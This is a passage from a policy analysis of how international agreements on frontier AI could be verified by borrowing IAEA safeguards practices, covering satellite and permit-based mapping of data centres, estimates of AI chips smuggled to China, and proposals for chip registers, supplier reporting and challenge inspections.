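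Whole-lab inspection would also be far more intrusive than complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and it would cover only the laboratories that inspectors knew about. To find others, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip producers' sales records with the declared projects, then check satellite images and electricity use. Their plan is strongest at checking whether declarations are correct. Like every other plan, it relies on the chip accounts to check whether they are complete.

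### The conflict between openness and security

A government may have good reasons to refuse inspections even if they would work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often pay for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating is only part of their answer. A state could in principle ease that fear by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a war.

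In their model, one state might arm in secret, while a second state watches it and can respond by attacking or building up its own arms. A deal requires monitoring that is likely enough to catch cheating but doesn't give the watching state too great a military advantage.

Leaving out an adjustment for future payoffs, the condition for honest behaviour in a deal without inspections is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

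Here λ is the chance that a period of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the other state would gain by arming, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

If λ = 10 percent, S = 100, G = 300 and k = 5, the expected gain from cheating is 25. If spies and satellites have a 10 percent chance of detecting the effort, the expected loss is 19 and the state will cheat. If inspections raised the chance to 30 percent and changed nothing else, the loss would be 37 and the state would comply. But inspections may also show the watching state which bases to bomb. If that makes an attack more attractive to it than the deal, the state facing inspection will refuse,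 and no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspections only where the risk seemed small.

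*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applied the argument to AI that August. It imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Each country would get a warning of what the other was doing without having to stop its own training runs. This is less than a limit on AI but easier to accept.

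Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets. If the two sides restrict access, more doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further checks. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot violations, but would also help them infer information they were never meant to learn from the same records.

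He compares this to the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No expert could have calculated the right number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley also says that even his modest agreement would fail if a lead in AI might bring lasting dominance, because the leading country would not want to give its rival a warning. The inequality above gives the same result. With G at 1,200 instead of 300, the expected gain from cheating is 115, while the expected loss cannot exceed 100 even if detection is certain, so no inspection system would be enough.

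Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would reveal little that foreign governments could not already steal. AI companies have many employees who change jobs and share ideas, and their networks are hard to defend against a state. This may be true of research methods. But access would also teach inspectors how a data centre's power, cooling and security work, and Choussat and Khoja suggest that a country could slow an uncooperative rival through cyberattacks and sabotage. A government that read their article might reasonably suspect inspectors of gathering information for such attacks.

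### The powers that never accepted full safeguards

More than 180 states have accepted comprehensive safeguards, so openness and security are not always in conflict. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are nuclear-weapon states and have never accepted such safeguards.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) points out that IAEA inspections are meant to stop material in non-nuclear-weapon states from being diverted to military use. If an AI agreement copied this arrangement, inspectors would search the countries least able to build frontier AI and largely exempt the two most able. Belfield's plan would similarly start with the United States and its allies and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

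The Cold War offers some hope. The United States and the Soviet Union formed what Asterisk calls a tacit partnership to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and they later let inspectors into each other's military bases. The base inspections are the closer precedent for AI, because the partnership mainly restricted other countries. But they were simpler than checking AI training would be, since an inspector can count missiles in a few hours, while a log of a training run needs interpretation.

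States may also lack a shared sense of the danger from AI. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states must agree a threat is credible before they act together, and that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich accepts that AI has had no Hiroshima, but calls it too simple to say that the bombings convinced leaders to stop proliferation. The NPT opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after the bombings, which supports her point.

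By late 2026 more people in the industry shared the concern, but the industry still had no consensus. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). President Donald Trump's September agreement with technology executives relied mainly on self-regulation.

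Horowitz and Kahn would rather put the effort into standards bodies, such as the agencies that coordinate civil aviation and telecommunications. These agencies are good models for making widely used AI safer, and states already accept them. But their members want aircraft to land safely and telephone calls to connect, so the agencies rarely have to search for a government's secret project. They would help little if the United States or China suspected the other of hiding one.

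An inspectorate that found a violation would need someone to act on it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the IAEA cannot punish a state and depends on the Security Council and individual governments. When inspectors found Syria in breach of the chemical weapons treaty, stricter measures stalled in the Council because Russia supported Syria. The United States and China both have vetoes on the Council, so either could block sanctions against itself. The other country would still have the inspectors' warning and could decide for itself how to respond.

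## What public and trade data show about AI computing

No state has to declare its AI chips, so an AI inspectorate would have to start with open sources and whatever governments or companies chose to tell it. Researchers outside the industry already use open sources to find and measure AI data centres. They do this well for large sites whose owners are not hiding them, but they know much less about how well the same methods would work on sites that owners were trying to hide.

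### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maps the world's largest AI data centres and explains its approach in *Methodology*. Its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or existing databases. They then gather satellite images, permits and company documents, and use models to estimate the site's power and computing capacity.

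A tip often gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

A data centre can look like a warehouse or factory from above, so the researchers look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Permits can add details that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States an owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list every generator and include blueprints. The application is a little like a safeguards declaration, but the owner submits it to a local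 authority for a different purpose.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first land clearing for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, to November 2021 and the first working building to April 2024. Images of the site therefore showed that something large was coming more than two years before any of it was working.

To estimate a building's capacity, the researchers start with its cooling, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. An image of one Omaha building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI has a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts these features into a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

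144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. But the site's entry lists only 79 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment) per building, and the usual allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies would not explain why the cooling capacity is so much larger. The check is therefore good evidence that the model can estimate cooling capacity from fan sizes, but it does not show that a building's computers need all the cooling installed.

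The next step is to convert power into chips. Suppose each chip draws 1,000 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 for Google's servers, to cover the other equipment that supports the chip:

79 MW ÷ (1,000 W × 1.74) ≈ 45,000 chips

If each chip could do the work of 2.3 H100s, as Google's TPUv7 can, the building would hold about 104,000 H100-equivalents.

No satellite can see which chips are inside. Unless the owner discloses the type, the researchers infer it from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. The Omaha estimates show how much depends on this:

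| Building | Working from | IT power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The third building has the same power as the first, but the researchers estimate that it has nearly three times the computing capacity because they assume Google filled it with newer chips. If Google had used older chips, the building would look the same from above.

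### How wrong the estimates can be

In principle, a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. When Epoch AI could compare a prediction with another figure, the prediction was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI had used some of that data to tune the model, so errors at a new site are probably larger. It estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

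Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Amazon's standard building poses a different problem, because it has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of chips.

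The best protection against a wrong source is to compare several independent ones, as the IAEA does when it evaluates a state. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Images sometimes also show whether a building is in use. At a CoreWeave site in Virginia, coloured streaks on the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*. But the streaks cannot show what the computers were doing or for whom. Cloud companies rent much of their capacity to AI developers, often under secret contracts, so even a perfect map of data centres would not show who was training a frontier model.

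### Current coverage

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its map of 96 data centres covers 46 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. The 90 percent range is wide, from 30 to 79 percent, because the world total is also an estimate. Epoch AI reports that the mapped data centres have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

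A year earlier the figure was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Much of the increase is real, but part of it comes from a change in the measure, because the older figure is a share of the computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered and the newer one is a share of what owners had installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had 12 to 16 million of them running. On those figures, 15 percent of deliveries would be 19 to 25 percent of installed capacity.

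Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, where permits are often public. Coverage of China is thinner, but the method can work there too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. The estimate is based on satellite images, the cooling model and company disclosures. Huawei had talked publicly about the site, so the work did not test whether the method can find a secret one.

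Trade records give a rougher picture of whole countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. The database shows that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. These figures are national totals, like the customs statistics that nuclear analysts use, so inspectors cannot use them to locate a particular building.

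### Why an unattributed chip is not a hidden chip

Koopmanschap and Barten use an earlier version of this data to ask how much computing capacity could be hidden. They write that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and about 15 percent to identified facilities. The figures are useful, but they are in H100-equivalents, not chips.

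In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which together had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. An inspector who mistook the second figure for a chip count would overestimate the shipment by about 1.2 million chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership starts from chipmakers' revenue and divides it among their customers, rather than following each chip from the factory to its owner. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much Microsoft owns, but it does not show where any of the chips are.

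After the 15.7 million, about 4.5 million H100-equivalents remain. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million belonging to other owners. There are several ordinary reasons why a chip might be in this remainder:

- Epoch AI estimates a total for Chinese companies but does not divide it among them.
- Many buyers are smaller cloud companies that publish too little for a separate estimate.
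- The "other" category in the published charts also includes some owners that Epoch AI can identify, such as Tesla.

Some chips have an owner but are not yet running in a data centre. By the estimates above, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were still being delivered or installed at the end of 2025. A search for working sites would have missed all of them, even though nobody had hidden them.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the data can assign a missing chip to a well-known owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where chips are, and its figures for China leave out smuggled ones. An illegally resold chip might still count as the first buyer's.

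Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very secure, because some chips may have left their recorded owners and the total number of chips is uncertain. An error of 5 percent in a total of 20 million would add or remove another million. Most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, although the error in the overall total is probably smaller.

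### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington, has studied what satellite images add to companies' own statements. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in detail. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's map, so the two projects are not fully independent.

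The first is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced that work had begun, and an image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and images up to August showed the steelwork still in progress. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

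The second is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from the following spring showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. In safeguards terms, the Memphis aerial photographs showed equipment missing from the paperwork, whereas the Ajman images tested whether a statement was correct.

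In both cases, people already knew where to look. FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding new ones. Even a very large data centre may look too much like other industrial buildings to be recognised.

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) uses software to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

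Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. Software that catches half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. A perfect score above 10 MW can also mislead if the sample is small. For example, software that recognised 20 sites out of 20 might still miss one in ten such sites overall.

Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising buildings in a test. If software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of 5 million commercial buildings would produce 5,000 false leads. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between Clymer's results and the FAS view that automated detection is still mostly an idea. Epoch AI's accidental discoveries in Ohio suggest FAS is slightly too pessimistic, although the researchers were already searching a business park known for data centres.

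Thermal images may help, but heat alone would not show that a data centre is training AI. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the company SatVu photographed the heat from a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The computers there were mining Bitcoin. Electricity records have the same weakness, because cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centres, use power steadily day and night. By 2024, US officials had identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

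### How detectability falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten combine Clymer's results with data on cooling equipment and power use. Their conclusions for sites that nobody is trying to hide are roughly these:

| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | How detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder, because the cooling resembles that of other commercial buildings |
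| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign outside the building |

If an owner is actively hiding a site, public researchers cannot rule out having missed a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a whistleblower could reveal a site of any size.

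These limits matter for the choice of a compute threshold. Satellite images might reveal a site that could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month, if its owner did not try to hide it. But they could not by themselves enforce the strictest proposed ban, because 1,000 H100s could exceed its limit in a month.

The first row of the table will also go out of date. The amount of cooling equipment depends on power, but newer chips do more computing per watt. 10 MW of IT power would support about 14,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio estimated for the third Omaha building, and about 51,000 at the ratio projected for the fifth. So even if satellites can always find a 10 MW site, smaller sites will be able to hold more and more computing, while better training methods reduce the amount needed for a dangerous model.

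In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should track chips, starting at the factory, instead of concentrating on data centres. They note that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity in 2023, so finding a large one does not show that it contains AI chips. Their argument is convincing for new chips, but the evidence is much poorer for chips that have already left the legal market.

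### Estimates of chips diverted to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have reached China anyway. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled there in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

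The researchers drew on reports by six news outlets and 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although the researchers warn that this data is probably unreliable. To extrapolate from known cases, they ran many simulations, each with different plausible values for the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of diverted AI computing capacity. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

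Epoch AI's first estimate of the computing power smuggled into China starts with evidence from outside the country, in indictments and investigative reporting. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected cases. The second adjustment changes the total more. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI uses 25 percent as its central value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

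Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, employees of the server maker Supermicro were indicted, but the charges have not been proved in court. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and resembles the IAEA's material balance accounting. Press reports said that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, but they are not necessarily in China, and the model includes the possibility that none went there.

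The second estimate starts from the market inside China. The researchers multiply the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and add an allowance for chips that never pass through visible sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

The rough agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they share some evidence and a few cases. Epoch AI averages simulated results from both, which produces a narrower range than either method alone. If both methods rely on the same mistaken reports, the combined range is too narrow.

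The headline figures of 140,000 and 660,000 make the two organisations seem further apart than they are. The first counts chips for one year, and the second measures computing capacity over a longer period. A comparison in the same units, published by Epoch AI, gives these medians and 90 percent ranges:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
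| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

(The medians for separate years do not add up exactly to the median for the whole period.)

The two estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 differ by only about a quarter. They differ more in H100-equivalents because CNAS assumed a larger share of older, slower chips. Epoch AI assumed that by 2025 about half the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and much faster models, so its estimate of computing capacity rose more than its estimate of the number of chips.

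The agreement between the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates for 2024 provides less support than two independent estimates would, because Epoch AI based part of its market model on the CNAS work. Both also rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to discover. As with suppliers' voluntary reports to the IAEA, a rise in reported cases may only reflect more investigation.

Neither estimate shows where the chips are now. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size that satellites can usually detect. But one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A few hundred chips would draw well under 1 MW, so if many buyers kept their chips in groups that small, satellite images would be unlikely to reveal them.

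## Which IAEA practices could be used for AI

Satellite images and smuggling cases give only a rough idea of how many AI chips are outside known data centres. An inspectorate would learn much more if governments declared their chips and suppliers reported their sales. The IAEA already collects this kind of information about uranium, and seven of its practices have a plausible AI version. A research institute could start one of them without permission, but several others need a treaty.

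### Which tools are easy and which are strong

In her 2026 study, Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Her criteria were the technical difficulty of a tool, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, whether anyone able to introduce it would want to, and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools in detail:

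| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of papers, news, company statements and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it alone |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about their models, such as misuse incidents and outside audits | Medium | Companies have to agree |
| Inventory list for each facility | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | Someone must have the power to demand it |

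These ratings reflect how easily each tool could be started. A ranking by how much each tool would reveal about a secret project would look quite different, because only the inventory gives inspectors a number to compare with sales records. Under Krawec's voluntary scheme, companies describe their own models, whereas under the IAEA's, governments report trade. The companies' descriptions may be useful to the public but would not help anyone find missing chips.

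Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask a harder question: what would work against a government determined to cheat? They borrow the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and apply it to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to check that the declared computing took place as described and obeyed the rules. They would also have to check that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large undeclared clusters existed. The study finds six methods, or "layers", that could each cover all of this if fully developed:

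1. security features inside the chips, which record what they do
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure, for example, power use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues include open sources, satellite images, suppliers' information and inspections for hidden clusters only in a list of 15 supplements, because a careful government could evade each of them. They still think the supplements are worth having. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might reveal the project.

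The two studies conflict less than their rankings imply, because Krawec looks for measures that could start soon, while Baker and colleagues look for measures that would eventually be enough. The first three of Baker and colleagues' six layers still need years of engineering. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, any of whom might report a violation. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer who could report it.

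Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because a developer may not need a large site. A developer could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it. Inspecting every data centre would also cause a lot of friction, because some run classified government networks.

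### Declarations of sites, chips and research

Most of the other practices depend on having a declaration that other evidence can contradict. The most detailed proposal for AI declarations is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries.

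Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and members would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a member could not easily explain missing chips by claiming they had broken.

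The drafters expect authorities to locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by day 10, but allow two years for the smallest. Even honest countries' first registers would therefore probably be incomplete, so an inspectorate should not treat every early omission as cheating.

Some governments already require parts of such a declaration from companies:

| Rule | What companies report | What authorities do not learn |
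|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks, that a general-purpose model has passed 10²⁵ operations or is going to | Where the chips are; models that nobody offers in the EU |
| EU energy-efficiency rules | The yearly energy use of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power | What the computers are doing; anything about defence sites |
| California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents with models above 10²⁶ operations; for the largest developers, also summaries of risks from internal use | Where the chips are |
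| China's rules on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion | Models that companies keep in-house |

A US executive order of October 2023 came closer than any of these rules to creating a register of sites. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the location of clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

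National regulators could collect the declarations and pass them to an international body, much as national accounting offices do for the IAEA. A government could require companies to declare most of this information under its own law, but passing it to the international body would require a treaty.

Declaring research would be much harder than declaring chips. Under the IAEA's test of direct application, a state can leave most medical research out of its declaration. But almost any discovery that makes training cheaper applies to frontier AI, whatever the researchers intended. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including methods for finding covert projects. Scher and colleagues would monitor some research and prohibit other research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for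 governments to keep track of many of them.

A narrower declaration could cover only research projects that use more than a set amount of computing. It would miss a small team that worked out a better algorithm on paper, but it would be short enough to read.

### Chip transfers reported by seller and buyer

Analysts who match nuclear trade records struggle with vague customs codes and quantities in different units. Analysts tracking AI chips could avoid both problems if the seller and buyer each reported the chips' serial numbers to the same office. If only the seller reported a number, it would identify a particular chip that inspectors could later look for in a rack.

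MIRI's draft treaty would require members to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within a country, and to get approval from the treaty's technical body. This would be a heavy burden when data centres are receiving chips every week. A simpler rule could require approval for exports and a report within a few days for domestic moves.

Exporters of the most advanced American chips need a licence for many destinations, and customs services on both sides record shipments. But no international office compares these records chip by chip. Such an office might quickly notice a gap like the one at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company.

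*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states and supplier groups, not the IAEA, run nuclear export controls, and that chip controls would also depend on governments. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could start a shared register among themselves. Their companies design or make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the memory for them. Buyers would have a reason to join if registration made export licences easier to get.

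The register would not cover chips that China makes and uses at home, or track chips after an unreported resale. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include work to detect illegal trade.

### A shared open-source database

Krawec's database would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, conference proceedings, social media posts and shipping records. Software would tag each item by country, company, model and hardware, and people would correct the tags, as IAEA analysts do. Epoch AI's public data already covers much of the hardware, and many groups follow new models, but nobody has combined all this material in one system for checking what states do.

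A university or research institute could run the database. Krawec also suggests a wider research programme on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The database would be a sensible first project because it needs no new law and would give a future inspectorate an archive. Old records can matter, as they did for South Korea's chemical enrichment test.

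A public database, unlike the IAEA's internal system, would let a government with a secret data centre see which clues analysts had found and remove the ones they had missed. The database's operators could publish most of the collection and keep sensitive leads in a separate file, but they would then have to decide who could see that file.

Coverage would also be uneven. A longer entry for the United States than for another country might only reflect how much each government publishes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation, such as satellite images, can reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power but are of limited use for checking rules on computation.

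### Analysis of the routes to a frontier model

An AI inspectorate could list the routes to a model above the permitted limit, much as the IAEA lists acquisition paths. A first list might look like this:

| Route | What the state would need | Where evidence might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise a training run at a declared data centre | False records of the work | Power and network measurements; staff |
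| Build a secret data centre | Thousands of undeclared chips | Suppliers' reports; satellite images |
| Split the run among many small sites | Undeclared chips and good network links | Chip accounts; staff |
| Rent chips abroad | A front company | Cloud companies' checks on customers |
| Steal a finished model and train it further | Access to a developer's network | The developer's security logs |

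The framework by Baker and colleagues is the closest published equivalent. They point out that a state planning to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a disguised run at a declared site and a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, a government that knew these odds would build the secret data centre. Its chance of being caught would then be 20 percent, however well inspectors monitored the declared site.

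AI routes are also much quicker than nuclear ones, for which two years counts as near term. With 25,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their top speed, a developer could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. Most of the warning time would come from earlier steps, such as buying chips and preparing a building, so inspectors should concentrate on those.

The analysis for AI would need frequent revision, because training methods change much faster than the nuclear processes in the IAEA's Physical Model. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

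Government institutes that test AI models could draft the first list, since it requires knowledge of training methods but no access to other countries. Like the IAEA's version, it would cover a state's capabilities but not its intentions. It could also omit a route because experts consider it impractical, as most specialists considered Iraq's calutrons. Scher and Thiergart mention that large numbers of gaming chips could be pooled, and many proposed registers would not include these chips.

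### Reports from suppliers

A company that sells AI servers may be the first to notice a secret project. Suppose a firm founded three months ago asks for 500 servers, will not say which data centre they are for, and wants them delivered to a freight company. A cautious supplier would refuse. If AI verification adopted the IAEA's practice, the supplier would also report the enquiry so that inspectors could check whether the firm had approached other suppliers.

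Besides chipmakers, the manufacturers of other equipment that data centres need, such as large transformers, backup generators and specialised cooling systems, could report orders that did not match any declared site. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities search several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors could check samples of these records, which would protect most of the companies' business secrets.

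US export-control law already requires American companies to screen customers, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department published a list of warning signs that AI chips are being diverted. But no international body receives the companies' reports. Exporting governments could pool these reports at first, and an inspectorate could later set up a unit like the IAEA's trade analysis team.

This practice should work better for AI chips than for nuclear dual-use goods, because the few companies that sell most of the chips know exactly what they are for. The suppliers' motives are a bigger concern, since a smuggled chip earns its maker as much as a legal one. A Chinese chipmaker is also unlikely to report its own government's project. Even an honest supplier usually knows only the first buyer, who may resell the chips.

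### The right to ask questions and visit

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country with a concern about another would notify it, and the other country would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain within five days. If the explanation was not convincing, the treaty's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. The country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order. Until then, officials could watch the site and search any vehicle that left. This would improve on what happened in Iraq, where inspectors had to chase the convoy.

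However, the draft has a serious flaw. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and could order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is partly based, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. With only two members, the AI council might instead allow each country a fixed number of visits to the other. The draft already caps visits at 20 a year in any country.

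Existing powers over AI are much narrower. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developers of general-purpose models for documents and can evaluate the models itself. These powers apply to companies that offer models in the EU and would not help with another government's secret project.

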